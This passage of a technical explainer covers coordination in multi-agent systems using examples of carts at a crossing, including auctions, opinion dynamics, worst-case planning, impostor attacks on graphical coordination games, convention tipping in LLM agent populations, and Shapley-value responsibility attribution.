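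They are meant to remove high-cost equilibria, not to resolve a disagreement about who yields. The analysis is still useful for carts with one owner because it shows where coordination would change the outcome. It is less useful for carts whose owners have different costs or keep their costs private.

**Trading.** When agents prefer different equilibria, one agent can compensate another. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction in which agents take turns picking an outcome. With two agents, the one picking promises the other a fixed amount if that outcome wins. Each agent picks the outcome that is currently best for it, counting all the promises so far.

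Suppose yielding costs A 3 units and B 2 units, and each promise is 1 unit:

1. A picks "A first" and promises B 1 unit.
2. B picks "B first" and promises A 1 unit.
3. A picks "A first" again, because paying 1 unit is better than losing 3 and receiving 1. Its promise rises to 2.
4. For B, yielding now costs 2 units and earns 2, while going first costs 1. B picks "A first" too, and its promise of 1 unit reduces A's debt to 1.

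Both carts now choose "A first", and A owes B 1 unit. Neither had to reveal how much it would lose by yielding. If the picks start repeating without agreement, the auction reduces the promises. Im and colleagues prove that the auction ends within a number of steps they can calculate in advance.

The auction needs a broadcast channel, a fixed order of turns, public rules and something to trade that every agent values. The main example is aircraft that must agree on the order in which to pass a waypoint, and they may have minutes to spare. Two carts about to collide have no time for an auction. The auction itself also doesn't force the loser to yield.

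**Opinion dynamics.** Qi and colleagues let each agent postpone its choice until the other's behaviour reveals which equilibrium to use. Each agent keeps a number, called its opinion, whose sign selects one of two actions. For two agents that must choose differently, the opinions *z*₁ and *z*₂ follow

d*z*₁/d*t* = −3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂)),

and the same equation with the labels exchanged. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the push stays between −3 and 3. If *z*₁ is slightly larger than *z*₂, the equation pushes *z*₁ up and *z*₂ down. While the difference is small, it doubles about every 0.046 units of time, and the opinions end near 1 and −1. At the crossing, a positive opinion could mean Go and a negative one Wait.

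This lets two carts with identical software take different roles, because any tiny difference in position or timing grows until it determines which cart takes which role. The carts don't need to exchange messages, since each can estimate the other's opinion from its motion. If one cart has already committed to an action, the other's opinion moves to the opposite sign.

The researchers simulated two vehicles in a narrow passage where one had to pull aside, with 100 runs for each pairing of strategies.

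| Pairing | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Both vehicles fixed on the same equilibrium | 100% |
| Vehicles fixed on different equilibria | 0% |
| Both give way to whichever is closer to the conflict | 76% |
| Priority rule against a fixed vehicle | 48–65% |
| Opinion dynamics against any of these, or itself | 100% |

When both vehicles used the priority rule and were almost equally close, it failed because noise and delay made them disagree about which had priority. In another test, two robot arms sorted cubes over a shared table. They succeeded in all 20 trials with opinion dynamics, 11 of 20 with a fixed leader and 3 of 20 with no coordination. The fixed leader caused problems when it was delayed, because the other arm kept waiting for it.

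Qi and colleagues prove their guarantee for two agents choosing between two options. The proof requires that both agents know which joint actions are acceptable and that the other agent is willing to carry out its part of one of them. The opinions must also settle before either agent acts, and each agent's estimate of the other must be accurate enough. With three or more agents, the opinions may not settle on compatible roles. In a simulation that assumed each vehicle met only one other at a time, a fleet of ten vehicles reached its destinations without collisions.

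Stationary carts can wait for their opinions to settle, but fast carts may run out of room first. Two carts that reveal their intentions by creeping forward must still be able to stop.

| Remedy | What it needs | How mismatch can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking | The same ranking and nearly the same data | The equilibria are almost tied |
| Inference | Visible motion and time to react | Both carts switch at once |
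| Communication | A working link and a reason to cooperate | A message arrives late or not at all |
| Trading auction | Broadcasts, turns and a valued asset | A cart must act before the auction ends |
| Opinion dynamics | A willing partner and time to settle | More than two carts meet |

### Planning for the worst case

A controller doesn't need to predict which equilibrium the other player will choose if it prepares for all of them. In a reachability game, one player tries to keep the system away from harm and the other tries to bring it there. If the other player is a driver, the controller prepares for every action within that driver's physical limits, whether or not the driver is hostile.

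The calculation starts with all the states in which no harm is occurring. It removes any state where, whatever the first player does, the other player has a reply that leads to harm or to a state already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the first player has an action that keeps the system safe whatever the other player does. This set is usually smaller than the safe set for a joint controller, which needs only one combination of actions that works.

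Following another car is a simple case. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The driver behind takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². That car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 43.3 metres

to stop. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 18.3 metres. If the car ahead can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it needs at least 33.3 metres to stop, and a gap of 10 metres is enough.

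| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Gap needed | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10 m | 4,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | About 3,090 |
| Stops instantly | 43.3 m | About 1,490 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap. Allowing for the car ahead to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third, even if no car ever brakes that hard. But if a driver leaves a 10-metre gap and the car ahead does brake at 8 m/s², the cars collide at a relative speed of about 7 m/s.

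The guarantee therefore depends on the limit the designer chose for the other player, since "worst case" means the worst behaviour within the model. A designer with good data on how hard cars brake can allow a smaller gap and keep the guarantee. A prediction that the car ahead probably won't brake gives no guarantee.

Caution can also stop traffic. Two carts with worst-case controllers both Wait indefinitely at the edge of the crossing. Robotics researchers call a related failure the "frozen robot" problem, in which a planner classifies every route to its goal as unsafe.

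Le Cleac'h and colleagues produced this failure with a planner less cautious than a worst-case one. It predicted that the other cars would hold their speed and direction, so its predictions never included a car making room. In 85% of 100 simulated merges onto a crowded motorway, the merging car had to wait for all the others to pass. With the game-theoretic planner, it merged between them in 96% of runs. Much of this gain comes from predicting that the other cars will respond, so the same prediction can be dangerous when a car doesn't.

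Worst-case planning doesn't always lead to deadlock. Suppose the carts can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². A stands at the edge of the crossing and must travel 3 metres to clear it, which takes about 2.45 seconds. B is at rest 4 metres away and needs at least 2.83 seconds to arrive. A can therefore Go whatever B does, as long as A doesn't stall.

Both carts can use this test without agreeing on anything in advance, if they measure the distances correctly. For both to pass, A would have to clear the crossing before B could arrive, and B would have to clear it before A could arrive, which is impossible because each cart must arrive before it clears. At most one cart can pass the test at a time, so (Go, Go) never occurs.

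If both carts stand at the edge, neither passes the test, and they need one of the remedies for mismatch to settle who goes first. They can use it to choose which cart backs away instead of which cart enters. If they agree that A goes first, B reverses 4 metres and A then passes the test. If they disagree, either both reverse or neither does, and both still fail the test. The mismatch then delays them but can't cause a collision in the crossing.

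## Faulty and hostile players in a coordination game

The remedies for equilibrium mismatch all need players willing to coordinate. A scheme that passes every test can still fail later if one controller gets stuck or an outsider joins the network and poses as a member.

*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies this problem in a graphical coordination game, where each agent plays the same small game with each of its neighbours. Two neighbours each gain 1 + *α* if they both choose action *x*, 1 if they both choose *y*, and nothing if they disagree. Since *α* is positive, *x* is the better convention. But everyone playing *y* is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone no longer agrees with any of its neighbours.

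Suppose ten carts each work one stretch of a loop-shaped aisle and meet only the carts on the two neighbouring stretches. Two carts can pass each other if both keep left (*x*) or both keep right (*y*), and keeping left is slightly faster. The carts use log-linear learning, so they usually choose their best response but occasionally make a worse choice. Without interference, they keep left almost all the time in the long run if worse choices are rare enough.

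The adversary appears to *k* of the agents as an extra neighbour that always plays *y*. Each of those agents gains an extra payoff of 1 for playing *y*, although agreeing with the adversary is worth nothing to the team.

### The threshold for a fixed influence

If the adversary always influences the same agents, this is still a potential game. The potential counts the value of each agreement once, including agreements with impostors. A ring of *n* agents has *n* links, so the potential is *n*(1 + *α*) when everyone plays *x* and *n* + *k* when everyone plays *y*. In the long run, log-linear learning favours the joint action with the highest potential, so *y* can win only if

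*n* + *k* > *n*(1 + *α*), or *α* < *k*/*n*.

Brown and colleagues prove that the adversary can attain this bound by spreading its influence evenly around the ring. Concentrating it on adjacent agents can fail. For example, with 20 agents, *α* = 0.45 and impostors influencing ten agents in a row, the potential is 30 if everyone plays *y* but 32.05 if only the ten influenced agents do, so the other ten stay on *x*.

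On any network, the threshold for a fixed influence is at most *k* divided by the number of links. Ten agents in a ring have ten links, so one impostor can succeed only if *α* is below 0.1. If all ten are linked to each other, they have 45 links and the threshold is at most 0.022.

### Why movement matters

An impostor that moves to a random agent at every step raises the threshold on the ring of ten from 0.1 to 0.5. The threshold depends on how much payoff the agents must give up to switch from one convention to the other. Under log-linear learning, an agent makes a move that loses payoff *c* with probability of roughly exp(−*βc*), so when *β* is large, the route with the smallest total loss is by far the most likely.

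When every agent plays *x*, an agent that switches to *y* gives up 2(1 + *α*) and gains 1 from the impostor, a net loss of 1 + 2*α*. Its neighbour then has one neighbour playing *x* and one playing *y*. Without the impostor, this neighbour loses *α* by switching too. With the impostor beside it, *y* is worth 2 and *x* only 1 + *α*, so it loses nothing by switching as long as *α* is below 1.

A fixed impostor helps only the first agent. The next eight each lose *α*, and the last one gains by joining the rest. A moving impostor eventually reaches whichever agent is next in line, so only the first switch involves a loss. When agents switch back to *x*, the first to leave *y* loses 2 if the impostor is elsewhere, and *x* then spreads without further loss.

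| | Fixed impostor | Randomly moving impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss from all *x* to all *y* | 1 + 10*α* | 1 + 2*α* |
| Total loss from all *y* to all *x* | 2 | 2 |
| *y* wins in the long run if | *α* < 0.1 | *α* < 0.5 |

An adversary that sees the current actions can also choose where to move. With one impostor, the threshold is the same as for random movement, but with more impostors the two differ greatly. The next table gives the thresholds for a ring of ten.

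| Agents influenced at once | Fixed | Random | By design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The random column doesn't change because even with nine random impostors, any given agent is sometimes free of their influence, and the system can then leave *y* as easily as before. Brown and colleagues describe this adversary as "all offense and no defense". An adversary that moves its impostors deliberately can also defend by placing one at each end of a growing group of *x* agents, so that the agents on the edge prefer to stay on *y*.

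These thresholds apply in the limit of very long times and very large *β*. At *β* = 10 and *α* = 0.4, an agent beside an impostor makes the first switch to *y* about once in 66 million updates. With one random impostor among ten carts and one update a second, this switch happens about once every 21 years.

Brown and colleagues also simulated a ring of ten agents at *β* = 2 and measured how long the agents took to reach all *y* for the first time. With one random impostor, this took nearly 100 times as long at *α* = 0.6 as at *α* = 0.4. With one fixed impostor, it took at least twice as long as with a random one when *α* was 0.4 or more. Adversaries that moved their impostors deliberately were at least ten times faster than the others when they had few impostors and *α* was large. The researchers conclude that the long-run thresholds predict short-term behaviour poorly.

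When everyone plays *y*, the carts are slower but still pass each other safely. The change between conventions is dangerous because any mixture of the two on a ring includes at least two pairs of neighbours that disagree and so meet head-on.

### A stuck controller

A cart whose controller is stuck on "keep right" resembles the fixed adversary, since it always plays *y* and rewards its neighbours for doing the same. But it is also a real member of the ring, and its two neighbours need to pass it. If the other nine carts keep left, the two links to the stuck cart are worth nothing and the other eight links are worth 8(1 + *α*) in total. If all ten carts keep right, the total is 10. The others therefore follow the stuck cart in the long run if *α* is below 0.25, a higher threshold than the 0.1 for one fixed adversary.

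Following it is also the best the other nine can do. At *α* = 0.2, the links are worth a total of 10 if everyone keeps right and 9.6 if the nine keep left. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) note in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* that log-linear learning still maximises the team's total payoff when some agents can play only *y*. An impostor, in contrast, can reduce that total. At *α* = 0.05, it lowers the ring's total from 10.5 to 10.

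The stuck cart also stays in place and its fault isn't aimed at particular carts, so the thresholds for moving adversaries don't apply. They could apply to another kind of accidental fault, such as radio interference that each time makes a different cart detect a non-existent neighbour on its right. Following a stuck controller makes sense only if *y* is safe. If *y* means driving too fast, the payoffs are wrong, and maximising them spreads the fault, much as the stuck speed report did among carts that averaged.

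### Committed agents among language models

In populations of language-model agents, no designer sets *α*. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each choose one of two names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Once a population of 24 or 48 agents had agreed on a name, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. Like a stuck controller, these were real partners with which the other agents had to coordinate.

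The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. In one case, agents built on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, even though agents with no history showed no significant preference between the two names. The preference developed as the agents interacted, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

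Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used a mathematical model of large populations to find the threshold for switching between every pair in a set of eight conventions. In populations of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could move the group from one convention to another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible directly at any share but became possible through an intermediate convention. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step reduced the total commitment needed. Still, a convention that withstands a direct challenge may fall to an indirect one, so a designer needs to test it against more than one alternative.

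The conventions in both studies were harmless labels and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a deployed system. The large differences between models are a reason to measure each population separately.

### Adversaries that want disorder

Paarporn, Canty and colleagues consider an adversary that wants to lower the team's total payoff and may promote either convention. They compare two advantages it could have on very large rings: moving in response to the agents' actions, and knowing which agents are neighbours. If the adversary can influence a share of the agents smaller than *α*, it does more damage with the ability to move alone than with knowledge of the neighbours alone. Above *α*, the reverse is true.

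Their formulas give the following results for *α* = 0.5.

| Adversary | Lowest payoff it can force, as a share of the best | Share of agents it must influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, does not know the network | 67% | 100% |
| Moving, does not know the network | 67% | Any share above zero |
| Fixed, knows the network | 52% | 86% |
| Moving, knows the network | 52% | 29% |

At 67%, everyone plays *y*. At 52%, the ring repeats a pattern of five agents on *y* and two on *x*, so two of every seven neighbouring pairs disagree. For the carts, those pairs would meet head-on, which is much worse than everyone keeping right. The payoffs understate the difference because a disagreement pays zero, which counts it only as a missed gain.

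Extra links help here too. If each agent is also a neighbour of the agents two places away, an adversary that doesn't know the network can do no damage once *α* is at least 0.5.

### Protection against one attack exposes the system to another

The operator could make impostors less effective by programming the carts to overvalue *x*. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019) analyses the drawbacks of doing this. It distinguishes a broad attack, in which every agent gets one impostor promoting *x* or *y*, from a focused attack, which forces some agents to play a fixed action, as a stuck controller would.

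Suppose the true value of *α* is 0.25. The table shows the largest share of the achievable payoff that the team can lose, over all networks and all attacks of each type.

| Value of *α* programmed into the agents | Worst loss, broad attack | Worst loss, focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the true value) | 60% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 38% |
| 1.51 | 0% | 50% |

A small network shows how the focused losses arise. A free agent has three neighbours, two stuck on *y* and one stuck on *x*. Agreeing with the two is worth 2, and agreeing with the one is worth 1.25. If *α* is programmed as 1, the agent wrongly values agreeing with the one at 2, sees a tie and may choose *x*. The team then loses 0.75 of a possible 2, or about 38%.

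Choosing the programmed value at random improves the trade-off. If the operator uses 0.25 or 1.51 with equal probability, the worst expected losses are 30% for a broad attack and 25% for a focused one. A fixed value of 0.67 has about the same focused loss but a broad loss of 40%. The 30% and 25% figures are averages over the operator's random choice, and an adversary that learns the choice before attacking can do more damage.

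The best defence also depends on what the adversary wants. In *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020), the operator arranges a fixed number of links between agents before the attack. A malicious adversary tries to do as much harm as possible, while an "advertiser" only wants many agents to play *y*, so it may use its impostors on isolated agents whose choices hardly matter. In one example, the operator could keep all the linked agents on *x* against a malicious adversary with fewer than 117 impostors, or an advertiser with fewer than 183. Planning for the worst case was nearly optimal against weak adversaries of either type. Against moderately strong ones, it lost much of the payoff that the operator could have kept by knowing it faced an advertiser.

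### Planning for a partner that deviates

A player can also protect itself by relying less on the others. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) illustrates how fragile an equilibrium can be with two controllers that share a state. The state grows by 5% a step if neither acts. At the Nash equilibrium, their combined action makes it shrink by about 2% a step for most of the run. If each supplies half of the correction and one stops, the state grows by 1.5% a step.

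Their remedy has each player plan against an imaginary opponent that controls all the other players' actions. The opponent tries to raise the player's cost but pays a penalty for departing from what the others are expected to do. If *u* is the player's own plan, *v* the others' expected actions and *d* the opponent's choice, the player minimises the largest value over *d* of

cost(*u*, *d*) − *m*‖*d* − *v*‖².

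When *m* is very large, departures are penalised so heavily that the player assumes the others won't make them, as at a Nash equilibrium. As *m* shrinks, the plan approaches the worst-case planning of a reachability game. A player can set a different *m* for each partner, so cart A could use a larger *m* for a cart from its own fleet than for a visiting robot.

*Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (April 2026) tested this on a small network where a central agent had 20 steps to reach a target. When two of the agent's neighbours turned adversarial, the Nash policy performed much worse, while the robust policy stayed much closer to its planned path. The method limits how much a deviation raises the player's cost, which is weaker than a guarantee of safety.

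### Dividing responsibility after a violation

After a collision, an engineer needs to know which controller to change. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, treat this as a coalitional game, where the question is how much each group of agents could have achieved by acting together. For every moment in the recorded run and every group of agents, the method does the following:

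1. It replaces the group's actions at that moment with the safest available ones.
2. It leaves the other agents' actions at that moment as recorded.
3. It assumes that everyone acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. It calculates the probability that the violation still happens.

The method adds up these probabilities over all moments. It then uses the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over every possible order of adding agents to the group one at a time. Finally, it scales the results so the agents' shares of responsibility sum to one.

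Suppose both carts chose Go at the crossing.

| Who acts safely instead | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

If A joins the group first, A removes all the risk and B removes none. If B joins first, the reverse is true. Averaged over the two orders, each cart removes half the risk, so each bears half the responsibility.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on three types of crash from US road safety data, which they rebuilt in a driving simulator.

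| Crash | Shares of responsibility |
|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a pedestrian | That car 1, the other car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle, with a third vehicle nearby | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | Car 1, truck 0 |

The calculations took between 1.6 and 88 seconds, with each road divided into at most 12 cells and every manoeuvre assumed to succeed. The results also depend on which alternatives the model includes. The truck bears no responsibility because its only option in the model was to continue in its lane. If it could have braked and braking would have prevented the crash, it would have shared the responsibility.

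The third step can also cause the method to miss an agent that used up everyone's safety margin. Suppose A speeds towards the crossing until it can no longer stop, and B, which still can, goes anyway and they collide. The method assumes that B would act safely after A sped up, so it treats the collision as still avoidable at that point and assigns A no responsibility for speeding. B bears all the responsibility because only B could have prevented the collision at the last moment.

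Suppose a rule required B to yield to A. The equal split does not reflect this rule, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out norms and law. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which also divides blame with the Shapley value, leaves legal norms to future work. One way to include the rule would be to replace only the actions that broke it. A's Go was permitted, so it stays. Only B can then prevent the collision, so B's share rises from a half to one.

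The right split depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find the controller that did not behave as promised, the split should take the rule into account, because A was entitled to rely on B. The equal split is useful for preventing the next collision because it reflects that A could have waited too, so a better sensor on A might help as much as a repair to B.

The choice also matters if the carts take responsibility into account. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes Nash equilibria for agents that weigh their reward against the responsibility they might bear. If B would bear all the responsibility for a collision, A has no reason to watch for B failing to yield. If they would share it equally, A has a reason to hesitate even when it has right of way, which weakens the right-of-way rule. The paper also argues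 that a vehicle that could have avoided a collision entirely should bear more responsibility than one that couldn't. That seems fair after a crash, but it could penalise an owner for fitting better brakes.

The shares of responsibility in Niu and colleagues' method always sum to one, so the agents bear all of it. If the agents were the two crews at Überlingen, the method would assign no responsibility to the contradictory rules they had been given. An investigator who wants to include the designer or the regulator has to add them to the game, along with the safer choices they could have made.
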